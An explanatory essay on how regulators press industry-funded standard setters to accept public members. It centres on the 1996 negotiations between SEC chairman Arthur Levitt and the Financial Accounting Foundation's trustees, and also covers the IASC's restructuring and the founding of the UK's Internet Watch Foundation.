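# How regulators press industry-funded standard setters to accept public representation

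## What these bodies are and why regulators want public members on them

A private standard setter is an organisation outside government that writes technical or conduct rules for an industry, such as those followed by accountants, fire-safety engineers and car makers. Often no statute created the body, and the firms that follow its rules also fund it. Regulators rely on these bodies for expertise that an agency would otherwise have to hire. The worry is that the firms funding them have a stake in what the rules require.

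One common remedy is the public member, a board member who represents people outside the industry that funds the body. Who counts as "outside" is often disputed. If the law gives the regulator power over the body's board, the regulator can require seats for public members. Otherwise it must rely on informal leverage, which is its ability to change the body's conduct without issuing an order or a rule.

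### How a voluntary rule comes to bind

A private body's rules do not bind a firm until someone with power over the firm insists on them. A bank can write them into a loan agreement, so that a borrower who departs from them breaches the contract. A large buyer can reject suppliers that lack a certificate of conformity. In negligence cases, US courts commonly admit an industry standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. That evidence is not conclusive, since a court can find that a whole industry was careless, but few companies want to explain to a jury why they ignored a published standard.

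A regulator can also recognize a private body's standards, which means treating them as meeting its own legal requirements. An agency can threaten to withdraw recognition because it controls that decision, whereas it can't rewrite private loan agreements or tell juries how to treat a standard.

### The accounting model

US financial reporting is a well-documented example. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, has had legal authority since 1934 to set accounting rules for public companies. It rarely used this power, leaving most of the work to the accountants' own committees.

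By 1971 the committee in charge of accounting standards was the Accounting Principles Board, part of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the auditors' professional body. *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* (Wheat, Biegler and colleagues, 1972) describes how it worked. Its 18 members were all part-time and had to belong to the AICPA. Fourteen were in public practice, and by tradition each of the eight largest audit firms held a seat. The board cost about $2.8 million a year, of which the members' firms covered roughly $2.1 million by donating time and travel. Critics doubted that a partner in an audit firm could vote freely on rules his clients disliked.

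The AICPA had asked Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to lead a seven-man study group on the problem. The Wheat Committee, as it is usually known, proposed separating paying, appointing and drafting. Professional and trade groups, called the sponsoring organisations, would nominate candidates for a new Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF). Its nine trustees would raise the money, probably from voluntary contributions at first, and appoint the members of a Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The FASB's seven salaried, full-time members would write the standards, and each standard would need five votes. Members would give up all other business ties while they served.

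The auditors kept firm control through the AICPA. Its president would automatically be a trustee, and its board would appoint the other eight trustees, four of them practising auditors. Wheat and colleagues wanted this because they thought the standards could not be enforced without the profession's support. They also decided that all seven FASB members should have a duty to represent the public, rather than reserving seats for public-interest representatives.

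The Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF, 1977) describes the design after four years of use. By then, six sponsoring organisations (the AICPA and the associations of financial executives, management accountants, financial analysts, accounting academics and securities firms) nominated eleven trustees. The FAF's by-laws barred trustees from interfering with standards, even through the budget. Contributions made up $4.0 million of the $5.5 million received in 1976, and sales of publications made up most of the rest. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board (1973–present)*, auditors gave the majority of contributions before 2002, companies that prepare accounts gave substantial amounts, and users of accounts gave almost nothing.

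The trustees were a similar mix. Of the eleven in 1977, five were partners in audit firms, three were finance executives at McGraw-Hill, Exxon and General Electric, two came from investment firms, and one was a professor. The audit firm Haskins & Sells had offered $1 million over five years at the Wheat Committee's public hearing. Its managing partner was a trustee, and one of its retired partners sat on the FASB. None of this shows that anyone improperly influenced a standard. The big firms employed a large share of the experts, so almost any selection process would have chosen some of their people. But although trustees may not intervene in a standard, they choose the people who write it and raise the money for their salaries.

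Outside organisations took part directly in choosing trustees until 2008, when, according to Polley's *From the President's Desk*, the trustees took over the final decision on all appointments. The trustees also still choose the members of the FASB. *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB* (Umesh, 2026) reported their latest choice in November 2026.

### Accounting Series Release 150

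The FASB had no power of its own to make companies follow its standards. The standards got their force from the SEC's *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (1973), better known as Accounting Series Release 150.

Since 1938 the SEC had presumed that accounts were misleading if they used a practice without "substantial authoritative support", even if a footnote disclosed the practice. In Release 150 the SEC added that FASB standards had this support and that practices contrary to them had none, so it would presume that a company's accounts were misleading if the company rejected an FASB standard. The company's auditor was also under pressure, because Rule 203 of the AICPA's ethics code bound members to the standards of whichever body the AICPA designated, which was now the FASB, unless following a standard would mislead readers.

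The SEC gave up none of its authority. The release opens by restating the powers that Congress gave the agency, and it commits the SEC only to looking to the private sector for leadership. The SEC had already used those powers in 1963, when it overruled the Accounting Principles Board on the investment tax credit and let companies use either of two competing methods. A regulator's fallback power is this kind of authority to set the standards itself or choose another body to do so.

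People disagreed about the release's legal status. The law review note *SEC Accounting Series Release No. 150* pointed out that the SEC issued it without first inviting public comment. The audit firm Arthur Andersen later argued in court that the release was a binding rule and should have gone through notice and comment. The SEC (1977) rejected the argument and described the release as a statement of its policy views. Regardless of who was right about the law, the lawsuit is decent evidence that at least one large audit firm experienced the policy as an order.

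Day-to-day oversight was much softer. It consisted largely of meetings, according to a letter from the SEC (2000) to Senator Phil Gramm. SEC staff observed the FASB's task forces and held quarterly discussions with FASB staff, and the full Commission met the board once a year. A former FASB chairman had described the atmosphere as "mutual non-surprise". The meetings did not give the SEC a vote on who became a trustee.

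### Where the body's authority comes from

Before 2002, no law gave the FASB the power or duty to set standards, and no law gave the SEC a say over the FAF's trustees. So when the SEC wanted more public trustees in 1996, it had to press the FAF for them.

By contrast, the law requires FINRA, the brokers' regulator, to have at least one director from outside the brokerage industry, so the SEC does not have to bargain for one. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by its members, that makes and enforces rules for them under a statute and the SEC's supervision. The U.S. Congress set up the legal framework for brokers' associations of this type in the *Maloney Act* (1938). Under today's U.S. Code, the SEC may register such an association only if its rules give members fair representation in the choice of directors and provide for disciplining members, with penalties up to expulsion.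 At least one director must also represent issuers and investors and have no association with a broker or dealer.

Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains, in its summary of a federal appeals court ruling, that expulsion from FINRA amounts to expulsion from the industry because nearly every firm that trades securities has to join. The ruling also shows that holding power under a statute can expose a private body to legal challenge. Alpine Securities, a broker, had challenged FINRA's power to expel it without prior SEC review. The court thought Alpine was likely to win under the private nondelegation doctrine, which forbids giving governmental authority to a private body unless an accountable agency makes the final decision.

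The Wheat Committee had rejected a scheme for accountants modelled on the one for brokers. Every accountant practising before the SEC would presumably have had to join a single organisation, and the committee expected SEC supervision to spread from accounting standards to ethics and auditing. It also opposed having the SEC adopt each standard as a formal rule, because this would cause delay and the committee feared that able people would lose their commitment if an agency could redo their work. These objections are reasonable, but when a standard setter has no basis in statute, investors have no statutory right to a seat on it.

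The European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) fall somewhere between the FASB and FINRA. They are private, but the European Commission can formally ask them for standards to support an EU law, as it has done for the AI Act. They may decline. If they accept, and the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is legally presumed to satisfy the requirements the standard covers. EU law also requires the organisations to encourage participation by consumer groups, small firms and environmental groups, although taking part in a committee gives these groups much less power than a vote on a governing board would.

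The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed the FASB's position by allowing the SEC to recognise a private body's standards as "generally accepted" if the body met certain conditions. Its trustees had to serve the public interest, and most of them could not have had ties to a registered audit firm in the previous two years. Its funding had to come from a new system of fees on companies that issue securities. In its *Commission Statement of Policy Reaffirming the Status of the FASB* (2003), the SEC found that the FAF and the FASB met these conditions. It also noted that it could still write accounting principles itself and that the Act did not limit how many private bodies it could recognise.

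### The argument over public members

In *Remarks by Chairman Arthur Levitt*, Levitt (1996), then chairman of the SEC, argued for public members because of conflicting interests. Companies want accounts that make them look good, and the FASB writes rules for companies to protect investors. Yet a formula gave most trustee seats to the groups that the rules affected most.

He then gave two examples of how much an accounting standard can change reported finances. In 1992 the FASB required companies to record retirees' health benefits as a liability. General Motors recorded a new liability of $36 billion and reported shareholders' equity of $6 billion instead of $42 billion. In 1980, when Congress was considering deregulating savings and loan associations, which are US mortgage lenders, their accounts showed a combined net worth of $36.2 billion. At market prices it would have been between minus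 $78 billion and minus $118 billion. Levitt admitted that he couldn't say whether Congress would have acted differently if it had seen the market values. Many of the lenders later failed, and taxpayers, who had no representation in the process, paid for much of the clean-up.

The examples show that accounting standards matter a great deal to people who have no part in writing them, but they support the case for public trustees less than they seem to. The FASB issued the retiree-benefits standard while industry and professional groups still filled most of the trustee seats, so a board whose appointers had conflicts of interest still wrote a rule that many large companies must have hated. Levitt accepted that people generally regarded the FASB as independent. He complained that companies attacked the board afterwards and that the trustees, many of whom came from the same circles as the critics,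 largely kept quiet.

The obvious objection to public members is that a board would lose expertise. Wheat and colleagues wanted FASB members with long experience of financial reporting, and when they opened membership to people other than auditors, they deliberately excluded those who merely use accounts for their own purposes. A member of the board that FASB replaced had told them that even company finance executives should be kept out, because including them would be like letting the batter call balls and strikes. They replied that a batter may fairly have a say in developing the rules. That seems right for an executive with one vote among seven, but it helps less in deciding who should appoint the board.

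The objection is strongest against lay members on the FASB itself, who would have to vote on pension and lease accounting. It is much weaker against lay trustees, who judge candidates and budgets. A regulator worried about both capture and competence therefore has good reason to seek public members on the appointing body rather than the technical board.

The concern about political control is harder to dismiss. Wheat and colleagues thought government agencies were more exposed to political pressure than private bodies, and pointed to 1971, when Congress intervened in the accounting for the investment tax credit. Public members chosen by a regulator could bring the same pressure into a private body. Changing the source of funding doesn't remove the problem. The SEC Historical Society observed that the fees introduced in 2002 made the FASB more independent of companies and auditors, but raised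 a new concern about government intervention in its funding and agenda.

Levitt insisted that the SEC wanted standard setting to stay private and was not attempting a takeover. How reassuring that is depends on who makes the final decision on appointments. Under the 2003 policy statement, the FAF does, but the SEC expects it to give notice of planned appointments and to consider the SEC's views.

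## A complete example: the SEC and the Financial Accounting Foundation in 1996

The dispute over the FAF's trustees ran from December 1995 to July 1996, mostly in letters. Levitt wrote for the SEC. J. Michael Cook, who also ran the audit firm Deloitte & Touche, wrote for the trustees as their president. Both men said they were protecting the FASB's independence. Levitt thought companies threatened it, and Cook came to think the SEC did too.

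### From slow standards to silent trustees

Levitt's (1995) first complaint to the trustees, on 1 December, was that the FASB took far too long over important issues. His main example was its project on derivatives and hedging, which was in its fourth year and had no clear timetable. He warned that an organisation that needs half a dozen years to reach a decision will lose credibility. He also thought the trustees should support the FASB more and defend its process even when they disliked a particular standard.

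He did not ask for any seats, but he reminded the trustees that the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 gave the SEC the authority and the obligation to set accounting standards. He said the SEC would "seek alternatives" if the FASB could not do the job effectively and independently. He added that he would oppose any group that tried to take over the board's agenda or influence its technical decisions indirectly.

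Seven weeks later, one of the FAF's own sponsoring organisations tried to do so. The Financial Executives Institute (FEI), the association of corporate finance officers, wrote to the FAF on 19 January 1996, after a long fight between companies and the FASB over stock options. *Viewing the 1996 FAF restructuring as policy making* (Miller, 2002) quotes the FEI's verdict that the FASB process was "broken and in need of substantive repair". As Levitt later described the proposals, the FEI wanted a smaller, part-time board with fewer staff, an outside body in charge of the board's agenda, and a requirement that four of five members approve a standard. The existing rule required five votes out of seven, so three members could block a standard. Under the FEI's rule, two could block one, which Levitt said would give corporate interests an effective veto.

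The FEI and Levitt at least agreed that the FASB was slow. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined this in *The Accounting Profession*, published in September 1996. It reported that a standard took two years on average, but that the work on financial instruments had taken about ten years and was still unfinished. The GAO attributed part of the delay to self-interested pressure from companies and their auditors, which prolonged the debates. If that is right, giving companies more influence was unlikely to speed the board up.

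The trustees had already changed the FASB's voting rule in 1990, raising the requirement from four votes to five. Some current and former FASB members told the GAO that companies had strongly backed the change and that it slowed the board down. The GAO had also supported the change, because it expected the new rule to improve the quality and acceptance of standards.

Levitt wanted people outside the SEC to answer the FEI. In meetings, he urged the trustees and the heads of the six largest audit firms to speak up for the FASB, but by his account they stayed silent after every new attack. Miller and Bahnson write in *12 reasons to change things at the top level of the AICPA* that Levitt also made the request directly to Barry Melancon, the AICPA's chief executive, who refused. Their opinion column calls for new leadership at the AICPA, so it is not neutral, but it is consistent with Levitt's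 account.

The trustees were not quite as passive as this suggests. In a letter of 20 May to the FEI's president, Cook (1996) mentioned a reply he had sent in February and earlier conversations about the trustees' rejection of outside control over the agenda. So they may well have turned the FEI down in private, though that would have done little to help a board under public attack.

### The April letter

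On 22 April, Levitt (1996) sent Cook his demands in writing. He wanted a majority of the trustees to be people with a strong record of public service who were free of conflicts of interest. He also wanted the SEC to have the power to veto appointments.

Levitt made the threat in a single sentence, writing that a prompt response would save the SEC from "pursuing a direct solution" by amending Release 150, the policy that gave FASB standards their force. He did not explain what the amendments would be, so the trustees had to guess. An amendment could have been fairly mild, such as a condition on who the trustees were, or it could have recognised a rival standard setter. The SEC Historical Society describes the sentence as a threat to revoke the release, which goes further than Levitt's wording.

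Otherwise the letter was friendly. Levitt hoped the FAF would act voluntarily, and he presented the request as the latest in a series of reforms the SEC had worked out with industry. In 1993 large underwriters had helped revise how firms were chosen to sell municipal bonds. Brokerage firms were discussing pay practices that set brokers' interests against their clients'. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, had just announced a reorganisation with many more public members. The NASD is the closest parallel, but the SEC supervised it under a statute, so the FAF had more room to refuse.

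Levitt asked Cook to raise the matter at the trustees' meeting on 30 April, eight days later. He also made his case publicly on 24 April, telling the Economic Club of Chicago that faith in the markets would erode if accounting standards favoured companies over investors, or even seemed to. By mid-May the national press had reported both of his demands.

One of the FAF's sponsors, an association of investment analysts and fund managers, responded to those reports with a compromise. Its general counsel wrote to Levitt on 13 May (Caccese, 1996). He thought the existing system worked well, but he supported having trustees with public service backgrounds and suggested adding people from pension funds and mutual funds. He proposed a nominating committee instead of SEC approval. The public, private-sector and government trustees would each choose a member, and the SEC could select another trustee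 as chair. The committee would screen every candidate, including the sponsors' nominees, and the full board of trustees would then vote.

Such a committee would have given the SEC some influence over each appointment, but no veto. The final agreement did not include one. However, eight days after Caccese wrote, Levitt began to speak of a "credible selection process" and stopped mentioning approval. He may have taken the idea from Caccese, but the only evidence is the timing.

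### The trustees refuse

Cook (1996) replied to Levitt for the trustees on 20 May. He conceded that some of the FASB's major projects had taken ten years or more, which was "much too long", and said that the board was already changing its procedures. But he "emphatically" rejected the idea that the make-up of the FAF kept it from supporting the FASB. He thought the Wheat Committee's design was as sound as ever. He argued that there was no conflict of interest in standard setting because the trustees could not intervene in technical matters, though in the same paragraph he called choosing the FASB's members the trustees' most important duty.

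Cook turned down both April demands. He argued that a controlling majority of "public interest" trustees, as Levitt defined them, would shut out many people with the knowledge to serve the public well. The trustees would not accept SEC approval, or any arrangement that amounted to it in practice.

Cook also rejected several ideas that were not in Levitt's April letter, so Levitt must have raised them in discussion. One would have ended the right of the Securities Industry Association, which represents securities firms, to nominate a trustee. Another would have excluded elected officials from the definition of a public-interest trustee and kept them out of FASB business. A third would have created separate trustees for the Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), the FAF's second board, which writes accounting standards for state and local governments. Only Cook's side of these discussions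 is on record, and he may have described the proposals less favourably than Levitt would have. Cook wrote that together the suggestions would put the FAF under the SEC's control and in essence take standard setting out of the private sector.

But in the letter the FAF also offered to promptly appoint public trustees to two vacant at-large seats. The trustees themselves chose who held these seats, which had previously gone to the finance chiefs of a large industrial company and a large bank.

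That day Cook also sent Levitt a copy of his letter to the FEI, in which he said that the trustees would never accept a recommendation that exposed the FASB to undue influence from "any group or body". The phrase covers the SEC as well as the FEI, but Levitt now had the written defence of the FASB against one of the FAF's own sponsors that he had wanted for months.

Levitt (1996) answered the next day and was more flexible. He welcomed the reply to the FEI and didn't mention SEC approval or Release 150. He still believed that a majority of independent trustees would be best, but he now hoped for "an appropriate balance" of business, government and independent members. But he expected the FAF to hold off on independent action in the meantime, presumably including the two appointments Cook had just promised, and he reminded Cook that the SEC would take whatever steps its legal duty required.

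### Objections from Congress

On 20 May Levitt also received a challenge to his legal authority from Cox (1996), a California congressman who later chaired the SEC. Cox pointed out that no statute gave the SEC a right to approve the trustees, and he warned Levitt not to exceed the agency's powers. He wrote that federal control of standard setting might or might not be wise, but the proper committees of Congress should consider it first.

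Cox was right about the statute, but the FAF's role rested on the SEC's own policy, and the SEC could attach conditions to that policy more easily than claim a new legal power. Cox's point about who should decide is stronger, because whether a federal agency should control appointments to a private standard setter is a large question to settle by letter.

Gramm (1996), who chaired the Senate's securities subcommittee, wrote to Cook on 6 June urging him to reject the plan. By then the proposal was for up to half of the trustees to be public members, and Gramm thought even this would "make a farce of the process". He predicted that government officials and policy activists would fill the seats and turn the FAF into a front for government standard setting. Public interest groups that disliked a proposed standard could already say so during the comment period.

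Gramm wanted only the people who knew most about accounting to make the rules, but Levitt was trying to change the trustees, who did not make them. Gramm's complaint about the meaning of "public" was stronger. He thought the proposals treated unelected officials, and people with no part in economic life, as the only ones who could speak for the public. If Cook described the discussions accurately, the SEC had tried to exclude elected officials, which is a strange way to define public representation.

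A third member of Congress's position is less clear. The SEC Historical Society's archive lists a letter to Levitt of 15 May from Dingell (1996), the senior Democrat on the House Commerce Committee, "with concerns about" the FASB and the FAF. That description would fit an attack on either Levitt's plan or the trustees. Dingell (2000) told a House hearing that the FASB had probably had no stronger defender than himself, but Levitt and Cook each claimed to be defending the FASB too, so the remark doesn't show which side he took.

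### The agreement of 8 July

Levitt spoke in California on the day Gramm wrote his letter, and said that an agreement was near. He said he had asked in April for "a better balance" between public trustees and those from affected groups, although he had actually asked for a public majority. He also wanted balance on the FAF's nominating committees, which would choose the next FASB chairman, and hoped the SEC and the FAF could agree on criteria for selecting independent trustees. He did not mention approving appointments. Levitt told the GAO that he was not pressing for approval but would like a public member to lead the FAF.

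The two sides announced in the Financial Accounting Foundation's *FAF and SEC Reach Agreement on Changes in Composition of Accounting Foundation* (1996) that the FAF would create two new at-large seats, fill the two vacant ones and cut the seats held by sponsors' appointees by two. The AICPA and the FEI each agreed to give up one seat, although the FEI had started the year by asking for more business influence over the FASB.

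Three new trustees had already accepted:

- John Biggs, head of TIAA-CREF, a large pension fund manager
- Manuel Johnson, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve
- David Ruder, a law professor and former chairman of the SEC

The FAF would also invite Charles Bowsher, the head of the GAO, after he left government later that year. None of the four fits Gramm's picture of a policy activist, and Biggs had spent 18 years in actuarial and financial jobs at a life insurer. But three of them had held senior federal posts in Washington, including one who had held Levitt's job.

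The FAF selected them "in consultation with the SEC". The SEC could object to a candidate, but without an approval right it could not stop the FAF from appointing that person. Years later, according to CFO, the SEC also gained the chance to propose and interview candidates.

The table compares Levitt's requests with the outcome.

| What Levitt wanted | The trustees' answer on 20 May | The July agreement |
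|---|---|---|
| A majority of public-interest trustees | No, but public trustees for two vacant seats | Four more public trustees, for about half the board on a broad count |
| SEC approval of appointments | No, in form or in substance | Consultation with the SEC on the new at-large trustees |
| No nominating right for the Securities Industry Association | No change for any sponsor | The AICPA and the FEI each gave up a seat |
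| A definition of "public" that excluded elected officials | No | No such term |
| Separate trustees for the GASB | No | No such term |
| Balanced nominating committees and agreed selection criteria | Levitt set these out later | No such term |
| A public member to lead the FAF | Cook did not discuss it | No such term, and Cook stayed as chairman |

### How many seats became public

The Los Angeles Times' *FASB Panel Agrees to More Public Members* (1996) reported that the trustees had agreed to reserve half their seats for public members. The GAO also described a board balanced between public members and members from affected groups. Whether that is accurate depends on how one counts the trustees from government.

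Before the dispute, business people and accountants dominated the foundation's board of trustees. In a 1993 letter to the SEC's chief accountant, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (1993) itself described the trustees as predominantly senior executives from business and accounting firms. By June 1996 the board of trustees had 16 seats. The sponsors' representatives elected 13 trustees, and the trustees elected the other three to at-large seats. The GAO thought the public was relatively under-represented.

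The starting figures below are the GAO's count for June. The later figures are based on the GAO's account of which seats would change hands and on the assumption that Bowsher accepted his invitation.

| Trustees from | June 1996 | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Business and investment | 5 | 4 |
| The accounting profession | 4 | 3 |
| Government | 3 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 1 |
| The public at large | 1 | 5 |
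| Vacant | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

The board stayed the same size because the two new at-large seats replaced the two that the sponsors gave up. It still had 16 trustees when the FAF changed that number in 2008, according to The Accountant.

Five public trustees out of 16 is 31%. The share reaches half only if one also counts the three trustees from government, as the negotiators probably did. That is generous, because two of the FAF's sponsors were associations of government finance officials. In his June speech, Levitt listed governments, alongside corporations, among those who prepare accounts and want to look good in them. He had also treated government and independent members as separate groups in his letter of 21 May.

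The broader count has some merit for the FASB, because a state treasurer has no obvious reason to want lenient rules for General Motors. But the same trustees also chose the members of the GASB, which sets standards for state and local governments. A state treasurer has much the same conflict of interest there as a company's finance chief has at the FASB.

The SEC Historical Society describes a result more favourable to Levitt. It says that a majority of the reconstituted board represented "the public and users", and that preparers held only 25% of the seats. The 25% matches the four remaining business and investment trustees, but that group included investment professionals, who use accounts. The Society probably classified the trustees differently, so the GAO's count from the time is a better guide. The GAO had a connection to the outcome, since the FAF was about to offer the GAO's head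 a seat, but its figures agree with the terms the FAF announced.

Even on the strict count, the agreement ended the majority held by people from business, investment and accounting. They went from nine of the 14 filled seats to seven of 16, and then needed other trustees' votes to win. Before the agreement, their share of the seats had been well above their share of the funding. In 1995, sales of publications brought in 68% of the FASB's operating revenue, while contributions from industry and the accounting profession together made up about 29%.

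### A settlement without due process

Miller's main point is that the controversy arose, escalated and ended "without substantial exposure or a formal due process". Levitt and Cook used private letters and meetings to change the membership of the body that appoints the FASB, and they did it in 11 weeks. By contrast, the FASB has to meet in public, publish a draft and invite comments to change even a narrow standard. It told the GAO that these rules are more demanding than those for public participation in federal rulemaking.

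The people the new trustees would represent had no formal chance to say who should represent them. Even Caccese, whose association was one of the FAF's sponsors, wrote to Levitt in response to press reports. But a formal consultation would probably have favoured the FEI, because large companies can write detailed comments on a governance proposal much more easily than scattered investors. It would also have taken longer, while the FASB remained under attack.

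Miller concludes that Levitt eventually prevailed, and Levitt largely did so on the board's membership. But he did not get the majority he sought by any strict count, and he gave up the approval right altogether.

### Why the trustees gave way

The letters show the order of events but not the trustees' reasons. When the agreement was reached, Cook said only that he was pleased with the new appointments and that the change gave the FAF a strong basis for supporting its two boards. Any explanation of why he and his colleagues agreed is therefore an inference.

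Levitt's threat to reconsider Release 150 is the obvious explanation for the trustees' concessions, but it was not enough to make them accept everything. In Miller's account, Levitt proposed reconsidering the release after the trustees had failed to change voluntarily, and then he won. But Levitt had already made the threat in his April letter, and four weeks later the trustees refused both of his demands. The threat may still have persuaded them that they could not simply refuse and wait.

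Levitt's decision to stop seeking SEC approval of appointments probably mattered at least as much. Cook's most serious objection was that the SEC would control the FAF, and approving appointments was the clearest way for it to do so. Levitt dropped the request the day after Cook refused, and within about two weeks he was publicly reporting progress.

The remaining disagreement was also small. Cook's May offer of two public trustees would have given public and government members six of the 16 seats, and the July agreement gave them eight. Once approval was no longer under discussion, the two sides differed by two seats, which the sponsors had to give up.

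The sponsors' reasons for agreeing are less clear, particularly the FEI's. They may have feared that the SEC would otherwise start writing accounting standards itself, in which case the FEI and the AICPA would have lost their trustees altogether. Cox and Gramm had given the FAF some political support, but neither had promised legislation to protect it.

The most plausible reading is that the trustees gave up seats to keep the final decision on appointments. The threat made some concession seem prudent, and they could accept this one because Levitt had retreated. Since they settled, nobody found out whether the SEC would have amended Release 150 if the trustees had refused.

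## Listing what the standard setter needs from the regulator

In 1996 the obvious thing the FAF's trustees could lose was the SEC's backing for FASB standards. Other standard setters depend on governments in other ways. A regulator who wants to change a standard setter should start by listing what the body and the firms that fund it would lose if officials took action or withheld something they rely on. The list should include the firms' losses because the firms may push the body to settle even when its board would rather hold out.

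### Five kinds of leverage

Recognition is often the easiest form of pressure for a regulator to use. It can withhold recognition from a new body by doing nothing. Withdrawing it is slower and takes more work, because the agency may have to consult first, companies that built their systems around the standards will object, and someone has to write replacements. Levitt's threat to amend Release 150 was a threat to withdraw recognition.

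An agency with legal authority over a subject can also threaten to write the rules itself. It can make the first move quickly. In the US, it can publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking to announce that it is considering a rule and ask for comments before it has drafted anything. But finishing the rule often takes years. The agency has to gather evidence, defend the rule in court and keep it up to date, often without enough experts of its own.

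Police, prosecutors and regulators with enforcement powers can use prosecution to put pressure on the funders, but it works only if the funders may already be breaking the law. They can send a warning letter within days, but a case may last for years and end in an acquittal, which would leave the industry more confident than before.

Government purchasing departments can require a standard in their contracts or stop requiring it. US federal policy already directs agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards where practical, and it defines the bodies that write them partly by openness and a balance of interests. A federal buyer therefore has a reason to ask who sits on a committee. A new requirement can take effect with the next round of contracts, though it may reduce the number of bidders and raise prices. Purchasing gives the government little influence where it buys little, and the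 regulator who wants public seats on the committee often doesn't control the purchasing.

Competition authorities have some power over any body in which rivals meet to agree on rules for their own market, because such meetings can hide a cartel. Since 2004, US law has limited the damages a standards body can face in an antitrust suit if it notifies the authorities and its procedures include a balance of interests. An authority can open an inquiry fairly quickly, but usually needs months or years to reach a decision. It has to show harm to competition, so it can't properly use an investigation just to win seats for the public. It also can't promise a body complete protection from antitrust suits, because private parties in the US can bring them too.

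The regulators in the four cases below applied pressure mainly through recognition, prosecution and the prospect of new rules. Some also asked for a change in who made the decisions, but two did not.

### International accounting standards: a new board

Professional accountancy bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) in 1973 to write accounting standards for use across borders. By the late 1990s its board had 16 voting delegations, drawn mostly from accountants and companies. The delegates were part-time volunteers who met about four times a year.

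The IASC needed acceptance in the United States. A foreign company with shares listed there could file accounts under IASC standards, but it usually had to add an audited reconciliation to US accounting rules. *Creation of World Wide Accounting Standards* (Ruder, Canfield and Hollister, 2005) describes the reconciliation as, in effect, a second set of accounts. The requirement affected more companies every year. According to the SEC's *International Accounting Standards* (2000), the number of foreign companies reporting to it had grown from 434 in 1990 to about 1,200.

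Only the SEC could drop the reconciliation requirement. CFO's *International standard all for one or none for all* (1998) described this as "virtual veto power" over the IASC's proposals. Withholding acceptance kept some foreign companies out of the US market because they would not follow standards they had no part in writing. But this mostly hurt stock exchanges and investors, and the SEC could keep up the pressure without changing any rule.

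In April 1996, eleven days before Levitt sent his demands to Cook, the SEC announced that it would consider accepting IASC standards if they were comprehensive, of high quality, and rigorously interpreted and applied. It made no public demand about who should write them.

The argument over the board began inside the IASC, whose leaders set up a working party on its future. The working party included David Ruder, by then a public trustee of the FAF. In December 1998 it proposed that a committee of 11 would draft the standards and a board of 25, with 20 seats for national accountancy bodies, would have the final vote.

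The European Commission wanted control to stay with a large, geographically varied board. The SEC, the FASB and the AICPA wanted a small board of independent experts and objected to giving representatives the final decision. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the FASB and the FAF wanted the drafting committee to have full and final authority over its standards.

The SEC then privately threatened to encourage a competing standard setter if the IASC leaders' proposals did not satisfy it, according to a paper from the leaders to their board, quoted in Kirsch (2012). Michael Crooch, an American board representative, negotiated a detailed compromise by telephone, and the SEC agreed to support it publicly. The IASC's board therefore could not change anything significant, and it approved the plan unanimously in November 1999.

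The new structure resembled the FASB's. Nineteen trustees, with seats allocated by region, would appoint the members of the new International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) and stay out of technical decisions. The board would have 14 members, 12 of them full-time, chosen for technical skill rather than nationality. The IASB took over in 2001.

Levitt chaired the committee that chose the first trustees, and the committee first met in his conference room at the SEC. He also recruited Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to lead the trustees. These roles gave Levitt a more direct part in choosing trustees than the FAF had allowed him in 1996, although he was one of seven committee members.

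The board became more independent than it was representative of the public. Three of the first trustees held senior posts at Ernst & Young, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Deloitte, and others included the head of Pfizer and the finance chief of Mitsui. The constitution guaranteed at least three IASB seats each to people with backgrounds as auditors, preparers and users of accounts. The foundation still relied on donations.

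It is harder to judge how much of this the SEC caused. Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the SEC refused to recognise the IASC's rules unless the "club" changed. The SEC's public position was milder. In February 2000, three months after the IASC's board had accepted the plan, the SEC still expected to judge each standard on its merits and was only asking for views on whether to make the restructuring a condition.

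The private threat in Kirsch's account is better evidence of pressure, but the pressure did not come only from the SEC. The IASC's chairman recalled that the national standard setters of Australia, Canada, Britain and the US had reminded him that they could create their own body. The IASC's leaders had begun the review themselves. The SEC's position probably decided which design the IASC adopted, rather than whether it would reform.

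The SEC did not reward the change until 2007, when it let foreign companies use the IASB's standards without a reconciliation. In September 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, warned that the SEC might review that decision if the IASB did not receive full, stable funding, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC may reconsider foreign companies' use of global accounting standards in US* (2025). A regulator can still use recognition as leverage after granting it, although many companies would now suffer if the SEC withdrew it.

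### Illegal images online: a new body, with an independent board later

In August 1996 London's Metropolitan Police wrote to more than 140 British internet providers about newsgroups, the public message boards of the time. Chief Inspector Stephen French of the vice squad wanted the providers to block a list of pornographic groups, some of which carried images of child abuse. The Independent counted 134 groups on the list and reported French's warning that providers could face prosecution if they refused. Gold (1996) understood that two government departments supported the police.

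Many providers called this censorship. They also argued that the images would move to groups with less explicit names, where children were more likely to find them by accident. The threat frightened them enough to negotiate, but they offered the police a different solution.

On 10 September an industry speaker presented a scheme for rating content and reporting illegal material. The speaker had discussed it the day before with Cliff Stanford, owner of the provider Demon Internet. The introduction to the published *Rating and Reporting presentation* (1996) calls it the "direct genesis" of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which still handles these reports in Britain.

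ISPA, LINX and the Safety-Net Foundation (1996) issued the formal proposal on 23 September, less than six weeks after Gold's report on the police letter. The first two were industry associations, and a charitable trust had formed the third. The trade department had arranged the talks with the police and the Home Office in which they worked out the plan. One minister later told Parliament that ministers had welcomed the new body on the day the proposal was issued (Hansard, 1996).

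The IWF would run a hotline, assess the public's complaints about child abuse images and trace where the images came from. French had asked providers to ban a list of newsgroups, and The Independent later observed that the industry had set up the IWF specifically to avoid doing so. Still, the police gained a permanent complaints service, largely at the providers' expense, without having to test in court whether a provider was liable for what its customers posted.

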